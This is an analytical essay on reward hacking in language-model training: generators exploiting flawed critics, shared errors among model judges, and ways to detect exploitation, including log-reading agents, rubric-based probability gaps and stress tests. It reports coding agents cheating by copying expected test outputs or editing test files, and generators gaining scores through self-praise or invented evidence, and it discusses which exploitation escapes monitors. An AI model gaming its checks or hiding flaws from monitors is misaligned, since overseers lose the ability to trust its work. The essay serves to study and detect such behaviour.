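The gold critic failed partly because the training critics had learned from its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning critics without that step, the gold score fell in the usual way and exposed the exploitation. Yet the smaller critic's agreement with the gold critic on ordinary answers barely changed, from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two critics can therefore agree with a third almost equally often on ordinary outputs and still lead a generator to very different tricks. A developer who builds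 a training critic by imitating a stronger model should not also use that model as the reference.

The transfer to GPT-4.1 needs another explanation, because the training critics never imitated it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, and the experiment did not include a benchmark critic from another developer. The other two generators did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The study shows that exploitation can transfer between critics, but not how often.

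It also limits what the flat exploitation rates under Mahmoud's strong critic can show. That medical run ended before step 500, while the gold scores in this experiment rose sharply between steps 700 and 1,000. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the amount of data per step differed, but a flat rate over one training run is weak evidence that longer training would be safe.

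Anyone who read a few of these outputs would have noticed that the essay was missing. Even a very small audit catches this kind of exploitation, but its reader, like the critics, might overlook a subtle flaw in a research argument.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three critics each wrongly accept 10% of unsound arguments. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same unsound argument with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each critic's errors have a common cause, such as accepting any argument that reaches a widely held conclusion. That cause misleads all three on the same 5% of unsound arguments. On the other 95%, each critic errs separately at a rate of about 5.3%, which brings its total to 10%. The share on which all three err together is then

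5% + 95% × 0.053³ ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as many as with independent errors. The critics' individual error rates are the same in both cases, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

A common summary of shared errors is the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent critics that would provide the same information:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

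In the example, the average correlation between the critics' errors, ρ, is about 0.47, so the three critics count as 1.5 effective votes. Adding more critics can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.1 here.

The effective number of votes is a rough guide to the most important risk here, which is that every critic fails at once. As Afrin and Shihab note, the correlations between pairs of critics don't determine how often that happens. In the example, each pair errs together on about 5.3% of unsound arguments. All three could err together on as few as 0.5% or as many as 5.3%, depending on how often the pairs' shared errors fall on the same arguments. The effective number of votes is 1.5 in both cases. A developer who wants to know how often the whole panel fails has to count those failures against gold labels.

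### How much language models' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made such a count with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong.

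Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so departing from a narrow majority isn't clearly an error. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they provided 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide roughly twice as many effective votes, although this comparison favors people because their majority answer is correct by definition.

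Other studies have found the same problem with different models and tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight critics counted as 3.5. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as 2.6.

| | Critics | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
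| Kohli, chatbot answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 (calculated from the effective votes) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These figures also affect how a developer should calculate uncertainty. If ten critics each judge 100 pairs of outputs, the developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating the votes as independent can change a test's conclusion, and instead counts each pair as one observation.

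The evidence is mixed on how well choosing critics from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. In the sentence task, Kohli found that the corresponding difference was only 0.05. The most similar pair in that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9. Critics from different developers are still worth including on a panel, but they may make the same errors.

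An earlier and much larger study suggests that the overlap grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and answer keys contain mistakes, but neither alone explains why models from the same developer or of similar size overlapped more.

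Research planning depends on predictions, where models' errors may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which make every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, when a panel of models unanimously expects a research plan to work, the developer may have little more evidence than one model's forecast would provide.

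A panel can still help when its critics share errors. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its individual critics. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on the sentence task and worse on two related ones, but a developer needs gold labels to find out which member is best. Nearly all of these measurements concern short classification or preference tasks. None shows how often critics share errors on long philosophical arguments, or on outputs from a generator that has searched for such errors over hundreds of steps.

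### What scores alone cannot separate

The formula that divided the critic's score into quality and bias can be extended to several critics by dividing the bias:

critic's score = quality + error shared by all critics + this critic's own error.

Subtracting one critic's score from another's cancels out quality, so disagreement is useful without an answer key, but it also cancels out any error the critics share. In the example of the hundred arguments, approval rose by 20 points, 2 from quality and 18 from bias. If the panel shares half of that bias, its approval rises by 11 points, 2 from quality and 9 from shared error. The developer sees a 9-point gap between the two increases and may conclude that the other 11 points reflect quality.

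Adding more critics with the same blind spot won't correct the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that critics' scores alone can't identify this shared error. If every output were better by some amount and the shared error smaller by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. To identify the error, the developer needs outside evidence, such as expert labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

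Random errors in experts' gold labels also look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel of critics. If an expert wrongly rejects a sound argument that three critics approved, all three appear to have made the same mistake. A developer can remove this effect by using two gold labels for each output whose errors are independent, but that independence is hard to obtain. When Afrin and Shihab used two held-out models from different families as stand-ins for gold labels, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

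### What agreement and disagreement justify

If the training critic and a held-out panel apply the same rubric, a gap between their scores that grows during training is good evidence of exploitation. The growth matters because the critics will disagree about some outputs before training starts. If the panel's own errors stay constant, the gap also gives a minimum for the exploitation, since it leaves out exploitation of any flaws the panel shares with the training critic.

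A gap between the training critic and the panel can also grow because the generator has improved. Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers as answer keys for other models and found that each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A model used this way marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Similarly, if a generator becomes better than the panel at some kind of argument, the panel may reject sound work that the training critic rightly approves. A developer who sees a growing gap should therefore stop relying on the proxy score and have experts read some of the disputed outputs before deciding that the generator has got worse.

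Agreement among critics supports a weaker conclusion than disagreement does. If the critics agree, errors specific to the training critic probably do not explain the rise in the proxy score, but shared blind spots or missing criteria still might. Agreement may also become less reliable as training continues. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 arguments, of which 650 are sound, and three critics with the error rates from the earlier example approve every sound one.

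| | Unsound arguments that all three critics approve | Share of unanimous approvals that are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | fewer than 1 of 350 | 0.05% |
| Half of each critic's errors shared, before training | 18 of 350 | 2.6% |
| Same critics, after training moves half of the unsound arguments into the shared blind spot | 175 of 350 | 21% |

As with the planted flaws, only the mix of arguments has changed in the last row. So a panel whose unanimous verdicts were 97% reliable before training can be wrong about one in five approvals after it.

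A developer should therefore have the experts read both disputed outputs and some that every critic approved. Reading disputed outputs is a quick way to find the training critic's own errors, but a blind spot that all the critics share produces no disputes. A 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, as reported by Afrin and Shihab, also counts against reading only disputed cases. They used disagreement within an ensemble of critics trained on human preferences to choose which examples people should label next. The resulting critics were no better than those trained on randomly chosen examples, and the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

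## Can the outputs and the training record give exploitation away?

Critics that share a blind spot won't disagree about an output, but the outputs may still show what the generator has learned. A developer can save every prompt, output and score from training and, without judging whether the work is good, look for patterns that become more common as the proxy score rises.

### Comparing early outputs with late ones

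Suppose an argument ends with "This analysis answers every objection in full." The sentence is odd, but a developer can learn little from seeing it once, because almost any feature turns up occasionally in good work. If 2% of arguments contain it at step 50 and 70% at step 300, training has been reinforcing it, either because the critic rewards the sentence itself or because it tends to accompany something else the critic rewards.

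Length, factual claims, self-praise, disclaimers and stock phrases are easy to count. The developer should count them on the same prompts each time, because differences between prompts can hide a trend. Mahmoud and colleagues had this problem when they counted incorrect claims in their medical generator's answers. Across all prompts, answers that met more of the rubric did not seem to contain more errors, because hard prompts led to both low rubric scores and many errors. The link described earlier between meeting content criteria and making more incorrect claims appeared only when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. The correlation was weak (0.20), and the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise as answers met more content criteria, so the generator seems to have added errors mostly by adding claims.

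A change of style doesn't prove exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much longer the answers became in each of their four runs, and how the overall rating changed when language models judged the answers without the rubric.

| | Medicine, weak critic | Medicine, strong critic | Science, weak critic | Science, strong critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final length as a multiple of original length | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
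| Change in overall rating, on a scale from 1 to 7 | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Within each field, the run whose answers grew more also lost more quality. But the medical answers under the strong critic grew more than the science answers under the weak one and lost less quality, so growth in length does not rank all four runs by how much quality they lost. Answers can also get longer because they are better, since an argument that answers its strongest objection is usually longer than one that ignores it.

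A developer who has found a suspicious habit can test it directly by adding it to outputs from before training. For example, if appending a sentence about answering every objection raises the critic's scores for those outputs, the critic is rewarding the sentence itself.

### A critic with a known weakness

Detectors of this kind are hard to evaluate on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows for certain whether or when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL to get around this. They trained the generator on a score with a deliberate flaw:

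training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

The clean score came from a critic that applied a rubric. The bonus was 1 if a second critic found a particular feature in the output and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a warm or reassuring tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, instruction-following prompts and the medical conversations in HealthBench. Each run used one feature and one dataset, for a total of eight runs.

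The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, but not for warm tone in the instruction-following task or for fixed format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the generator's outputs for training to reinforce them. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the generator sometimes produces it.

Exploitation and real improvement again occurred together. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it to 44.4, and a bonus for warm tone raised it to 43.2, so both generators improved slightly while exploiting the critic. The generator rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1.

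### When exploitation began

Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation, which they call its onset, with two measurements at each training step:

- the average gap between the training score and the clean score
- the share of top-scoring outputs that contained the rewarded feature, according to fixed text-matching rules.

They smoothed both over five steps and looked for the first step at which both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and shares of 15, 20, 25 or 30%. The onset is the step that came up most often, and the range runs from the earliest step to the latest.

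In this setup, the gap is half the share of outputs that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all outputs have the feature. The onset marks when the rewarded feature becomes common, which may not be when quality begins to fall.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, warm tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Medicine, certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
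| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

The odds ratio measures how closely a feature was associated with good work before exploitation began:

odds ratio = odds that a successful output has the feature / odds that an unsuccessful output has it.

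An output counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Suppose 20 of 100 successful outputs and 10 of 100 unsuccessful ones contain a list of objections. The odds of containing one are 20/80 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

Features with higher ratios generally spread faster, probably because training reinforces good and bad habits together when they appear in the same outputs. Self-praise appeared more often in poor outputs, so training for quality would at first have discouraged it.

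The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on six runs, and only two of the ratios are above 1, so most of the features started out more common in poor outputs than in good ones. The ratios are also unstable. The one for fixed format rises from 0.86 to 1.01 when calculated over only the first 30 steps. The onset also depends on the size of the bonus. For certain words in medicine, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

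If the pattern holds more widely, odd-looking outputs would be an unreliable warning of exploitation. The first habits to spread would be those that usually accompany good work, such as listing objections in a research argument, and a developer would expect good training to make them more common anyway.

After the onset, all the habits except fixed format spread quickly. Fixed format was probably harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model for each habit, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for the other three but only 66% for fixed format.

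### An agent that reads the training record

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the onset from information a real developer would have. They gave their log-reading agent the prompts, rubrics, outputs, step numbers and training scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses, and they did not tell it which feature to look for. It could sample outputs from any step and write short programs to count things. In successful searches, it compared early and late outputs, guessed at a habit, measured how common the habit was at several steps, and narrowed down where the increase began.

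For comparison, the researchers used a fixed monitor built on the same language model. It read three outputs and the generator's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and checked each step separately for exploitation.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, warm tone | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Medicine, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
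| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent flagged all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the fixed-format run, where the habit spread gradually and the estimate still fell within the range. The fixed monitor missed three runs and was off by an average of 72 steps on the other three. Giving the monitor the training scores as well did not reduce its misses.

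The fixed monitor also processed only about a sixteenth as much text, which may explain some of its disadvantage. General-purpose coding agents that could search the same record flagged all six runs too, but their timing was worse. Comparing outputs from different steps therefore seems to matter more for detection than the specialised agent's design. The specialised agent costs about five cents per training run.

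A search has to include the middle of training to identify when exploitation began. In one development test with a different language model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps of a run. It correctly concluded that exploitation had occurred but dated it to step 631, when it had begun at step 116.

The agent was less reliable at identifying what the generator had learned. It described the warm-tone habit as padding with comments about the answer. A version of the agent built on another model identified when self-praise began in medicine to within one step, but labelled it a formatting template. Several features of the text probably changed at about the same time, so an agent can find when exploitation began by noticing a different change. A developer who responded by removing formatting templates would leave the reward for self-praise in place.

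### False alarms

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs in which exploitation occurred, not on the two where the generator ignored the bonus, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would also have flagged all six. The agent's accurate timing suggests that it was responding to something real in these runs, but it is not evidence that the agent would have raised no alarm on a run without exploitation.

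Some of the coding agents' errors show how false alarms could arise. In the medical self-praise run, an agent using Claude Haiku blamed growing length and put the start of exploitation at step 158, about 300 steps before the rewarded habit took hold. In the fixed-format run, an agent using Claude Opus blamed extra formatting and put the start 180 steps too early. Both agents mistook a change in style for the exploitation that Wang and colleagues had built into the run.

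False alarms matter more when exploitation is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are exploited, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 30% of the clean runs. It raises 44 alarms, of which 24 are false. A developer can estimate the false alarm rate by running the detector on training runs with a trusted answer key, although the normal changes in style there may differ from those in research arguments. Runs with an ordinary critic and no added bonus are a less certain control, because that critic has its own biases.

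### How much the rubric still changes the answer

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a different kind of signal based on the generator's own probabilities. If a generator has learned to follow a rubric, showing it the rubric should make little difference to what it writes. Their self-internalization gap measures this difference.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the generator's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same generator found those answers with and without the rubric:

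Δ = average of (*ℓ*₀ − *ℓ*ᵣ).

Here *ℓ*ᵣ is the average log-probability per token when the generator is given the question and the rubric, and *ℓ*₀ is the same quantity when it is given only the question. The gap is normally negative because the answers were generated with the rubric. It approaches zero as the generator becomes likely to write such answers without the rubric. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates a per-token version of the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used, here between the generator with the rubric and the generator without it.

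For example, if *ℓ*ᵣ is −0.6 and *ℓ*₀ is −0.9, then Δ is −0.3, and removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. If training raises *ℓ*₀ to −0.7 while *ℓ*ᵣ stays the same, Δ rises to −0.1, and the drop shrinks to about 10%.

In all four runs that Mahmoud and colleagues also checked with a reference panel, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily correlate strongly, so the turning points are more informative. Under the weak critics, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. In every run, its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training critic's score peaked at or very near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

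The result held for larger generators trained against the weak critic in medicine. At 14 billion parameters, Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same step, and at 32 billion, Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Across the three sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, while stopping where the training critic's score was highest would have lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. Δ identified a good stopping point, but the benefit of stopping there was small in these runs. A developer also has to train past a peak to recognise it, and so needs saved checkpoints to return to.

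The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse until they resembled those written without it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both weak-critic runs by having the panel score the answers written with the rubric. In medicine, those answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Greater length doesn't explain the gap's behaviour either, since answers grew most under the weak critics, where the gap stopped closing.

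The check requires fewer resources than a panel because it needs no other critic, but it does need access to the generator's probabilities and a rubric for each question. Its main weakness is its reliance on the rubric. The gap compares the generator with the same generator given the rubric to satisfy, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Under the strong critic in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original generator's answers on 78% of prompts. The gap also uses no outside knowledge, so if the generator has learned a false claim, it will probably make that claim with and without the rubric, and the gap will be small.

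### Changing the form and keeping the content

A developer can also test how the critic responds to the generator's new style. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes detecting exploitation by testing the critic. One such test changes an output's form but keeps its content, then compares the critic's scores for the two versions. A critic that judges content should score both about the same.

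In the example of the hundred arguments, the critic approved 60 arguments before training and 80 afterwards. Suppose an editor removes self-praise, stock phrases and unnecessary headings from both sets, and the critic then approves 59 and 66. The gain shrinks from 20 points to 7, so 13 points depended on the features the editor removed. The early arguments serve as a control, because their approvals would have fallen by more than one if the critic approved fewer arguments in the editor's style generally.

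The result depends on the editing. An editor who cuts a repetitive paragraph may also cut a step the argument needs, so someone has to check that the content is still there. A critic may also be right to reward some features of form, such as headings that make a long argument easier to follow, so the developer should decide before the test which features ought not to count. The remaining 7 points aren't necessarily real improvement either, because they include any exploitation that survives the rewrite.

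A critic that passes this test before training may still fail it later, because the generator can learn to exploit features that the first rewrites did not vary. The developer should repeat the test on outputs from each stage of training. Planting flaws in the content while leaving the style alone tests for the opposite failure.

### Exploitation that leaves no mark

The habits in CHERRL were easy to see once someone knew what to look for. Five of the researchers labelled 120 outputs as showing no sign, a weak sign or a strong sign of the rewarded feature, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 85, and all but one of their disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's successes mostly involved wording, structure or templates, and that detecting subtler exploitation may require closer comparison of meaning,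 a stronger outside evaluation or human readers.

Suppose the research-argument generator learns that its critic never checks what a cited source says. One argument misreports the result of a survey, and another drops a condition from a theorem. Both are fluent, and each has one false premise. The false premises share no phrase, and the arguments need not be longer than before. A log-reading agent might notice that citations have become more frequent, but that would also happen if the arguments had improved.

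The other two checks would do no better. A rubric item that requires evidence would appear to be satisfied, so the self-internalization gap could keep closing. An editor who preserved the content would also preserve the false premise, and the critic's score would not change. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model did something similar when it invented evidence for wrong answers. To catch an error like that, somebody has to check the source or know enough about the subject to doubt the premise.

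## Do findings from mathematics and code carry over to fuzzier work?

In most experiments so far, researchers could confirm exploitation because they had an answer key or had planted the critic's bias themselves. The developer of the research-argument generator has neither advantage and can only hope that some of the findings still apply. Three kinds of finding might carry over: the pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while quality stalls, a detection method such as comparing the training critic with a held-out panel, or a measured rate such as the share of exploitative outputs that a method catches. Each needs its own evidence, because a method can work in a new field and still miss far more exploitative outputs there.

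The pattern has the broadest support. It appeared with everyday instructions (Gao and colleagues), research plans (Goel and colleagues) and medical and scientific questions (Mahmoud and colleagues), although in all three cases the comparison came from other models. But a critic with known weaknesses doesn't always produce it, even in code. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, researchers trained a model to write programs and scored them with tests that were too lenient. This inflated the training score by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2, and wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

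### Rehearsing with a hidden answer key

A developer can try out a detection method in a field that has an answer key by hiding the key:

1. Train several generators on, say, mathematics problems, some against flawed critics and some against the true answers.
2. Ask the people running the detector to decide, without the key, which runs involved exploitation, when it began and how much of the score's rise was real.
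3. Record their verdicts, then use the key to mark them.

The runs with real improvement are included to measure false alarms. Even if 20 such runs produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. Wang and colleagues used nearly this design in their CHERRL experiment, but they tested their log-reading agent only on exploited runs.

The idea descends from "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Sandwiching uses a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less expert group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022, with exam questions and questions about long passages. People who could chat with an unreliable model answered more accurately than either the model or the people alone.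 A rehearsal for critic exploitation also has to train the model to win its judges' approval. This experiment did not, so it did not test what happens when a generator learns to exploit its judges.

### Code, from contest problems to larger projects

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. An agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program. The researchers withheld up to 10 tests per problem and compared three ways to catch cheating: the withheld tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language-model critics that read the problem and the program.

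On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught all the known cheating by two of the agents and wrongly flagged one honest program. The withheld tests did worse. Three programs that used a shortcut instead of solving the general problem passed every test, and some honest programs failed a test because they were slow or overlooked an unusual case.

This is encouraging evidence that critics can detect cheating, but the sample is tiny. The researchers confirmed 12 cases of cheating by these two agents, and judging by their reported rates, only about four were on clearly specified problems. A critic that missed half of all cheating would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also mainly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged and assumed the rest were honest, so cheating that escaped every detector would not count as a miss.

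Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided that problem by changing the tests to contradict the task, so any program that passed must have cheated. Given the same instructions in both settings, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as critics caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42 to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in larger software projects. Using critics as detectors still helped on the larger projects, but a developer who relied on the contest results would have greatly overestimated how much cheating they caught. If the detection rate can change this much between two kinds of programming, it is unlikely to hold for research arguments.

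### Proofs in ordinary language

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is harder to check than a program, because no test suite can run it. Mathematicians can still usually agree on whether it is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to mark such proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and list their faults. They rewarded it for matching experts' marks:

reward = 1 − |critic's mark − expert's mark|.

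If a proof deserves 0, this scheme gives the critic full reward for a mark of 0, even if the critic invented the fault it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the critic's reports to train a second model to check whether the faults existed and justified the mark. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating.

After this training, the average rating of the critic's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks remained as accurate as before. But the second model, which rated the reports, had also supplied part of the training reward, so the increase is in a proxy score. New expert ratings of the reports would show how much of the increase came from fewer invented faults.

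Checking a critic's objections looks useful for research arguments, since deciding whether a particular fault exists is usually easier than searching a whole argument for faults. But it doesn't help with faults the critic never mentions. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with an automated procedure. The critic examined each proof several times, and a second model checked its objections. If the second model confirmed none of them, the procedure labelled the proof correct. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a flawed proof would still have entered the training data labelled correct if every examination missed the flaw.

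Expert grades on the final proofs are better evidence that the work improved. Experts graded the generator's best-scoring proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and judged 20 problems fully solved. Each of those 20 proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. In this case at least, training against a language-model critic produced a generator that could write proofs that experts accepted.

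Research-level proofs are held to the same standard of correctness as competition proofs, but checking them takes longer and the first verdict is less reliable. OpenAI published attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five were likely correct. Experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about and were still reviewing several others.

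### Error rates in science and medicine

Gupta and Joshi compare critics' errors across several fields. In mathematics, programs that match a final answer against a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 7 to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take more forms, they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers. Language models that judge answers or apply rubrics more often err by accepting bad work. As tasks get fuzzier, wrong acceptances therefore tend to replace wrong rejections. Wrong rejections mostly slow learning, but a generator may learn to exploit wrong acceptances.

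The sizes of these errors are much harder to compare than their direction.

| Task and critic | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, answer-matching program | 0% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics problems, language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Medical rubrics, weak language model | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science rubrics, weak language model | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The medical and mathematics rates have different denominators, so they don't show that medicine is easier to judge. The medical and scientific rates match those of the weak critic in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, and the two medical rates add up to 17.1%, exactly the share of verdicts on which that critic disagreed with the panel. The 10.3% is therefore a share of all verdicts, whereas the mathematics rate, by the survey's definition, is a share of wrong answers only. If answers failed to meet 40% of the medical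 criteria, the critic would have wrongly accepted about 26% of those. The correct verdicts also came from an answer key in mathematics but from a panel of language models in medicine. Gupta and Joshi compare only the directions of errors across studies for reasons like these, and Ulurmak and Kurban also avoid comparing numbers from studies that measured different quantities.

A critic's error rates can also change within a field as generators improve. One critic in the survey, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weaker generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. It also wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A rate measured in mathematics may therefore no longer hold for mathematics by the time someone applies it to research arguments.

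The survey's evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some results have not carried over even to other models. Training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have seen the test problems before.

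### From checked proofs to unchecked ones

A mathematics release in October 2026 shows how an inference from checked work to unchecked work can fail even within one field. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was also publishing many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, which would be about 156 of the 372 results.

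Even if all 156 are correct, we can't conclude that nearly all of the other 216 are too. A false result can't pass Lean's check if someone has translated the claim faithfully, so any false results, however many there are, must be among the 216.

| False results among all 372 | Among the 156 with Lean proofs | Among the other 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (1%) | 0 | 4 (2%) |
| 19 (5%) | 0 | 19 (9%) |
| 56 (15%) | 0 | 56 (26%) |

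The checked results look the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right.

An earlier selection step could make this worse. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. Suppose the model really solved 300 problems, and the procedure for spotting successes accepted all of those plus 2% of the 3,700 failures. That would produce 374 apparent results, 74 of them false. If Lean then confirmed 156 of the real ones, about a third of the remaining 218 would be false.

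These numbers are invented, and the real error rate is unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions. Some manuscripts are hard for people to check at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), described a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". Neither the colleague's confusion nor the model's response establishes whether a proof is correct.

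OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts and revised 14 others within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawals are a poor basis for estimating the error rate, because they reflect only what people found in a day. They were also not independent, since a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

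A complete record of the attempts to write Lean proofs would support a better estimate of the error rate. Suppose OpenAI had tried to formalise 200 randomly chosen results, and 156 attempts had succeeded, 10 had exposed a fatal error and 34 were unfinished. The error rate would then lie between 5% (10 of 200) and 22% (44 of 200), give or take sampling error, and this range would also apply to the remaining results. In its announcement, OpenAI promised more Lean proofs as it obtained them but did not explain how it chose which results to formalise. Short proofs, and those that build on mathematics already in Lean's library, are probably easier to formalise and may be wrong more or less often than the rest.

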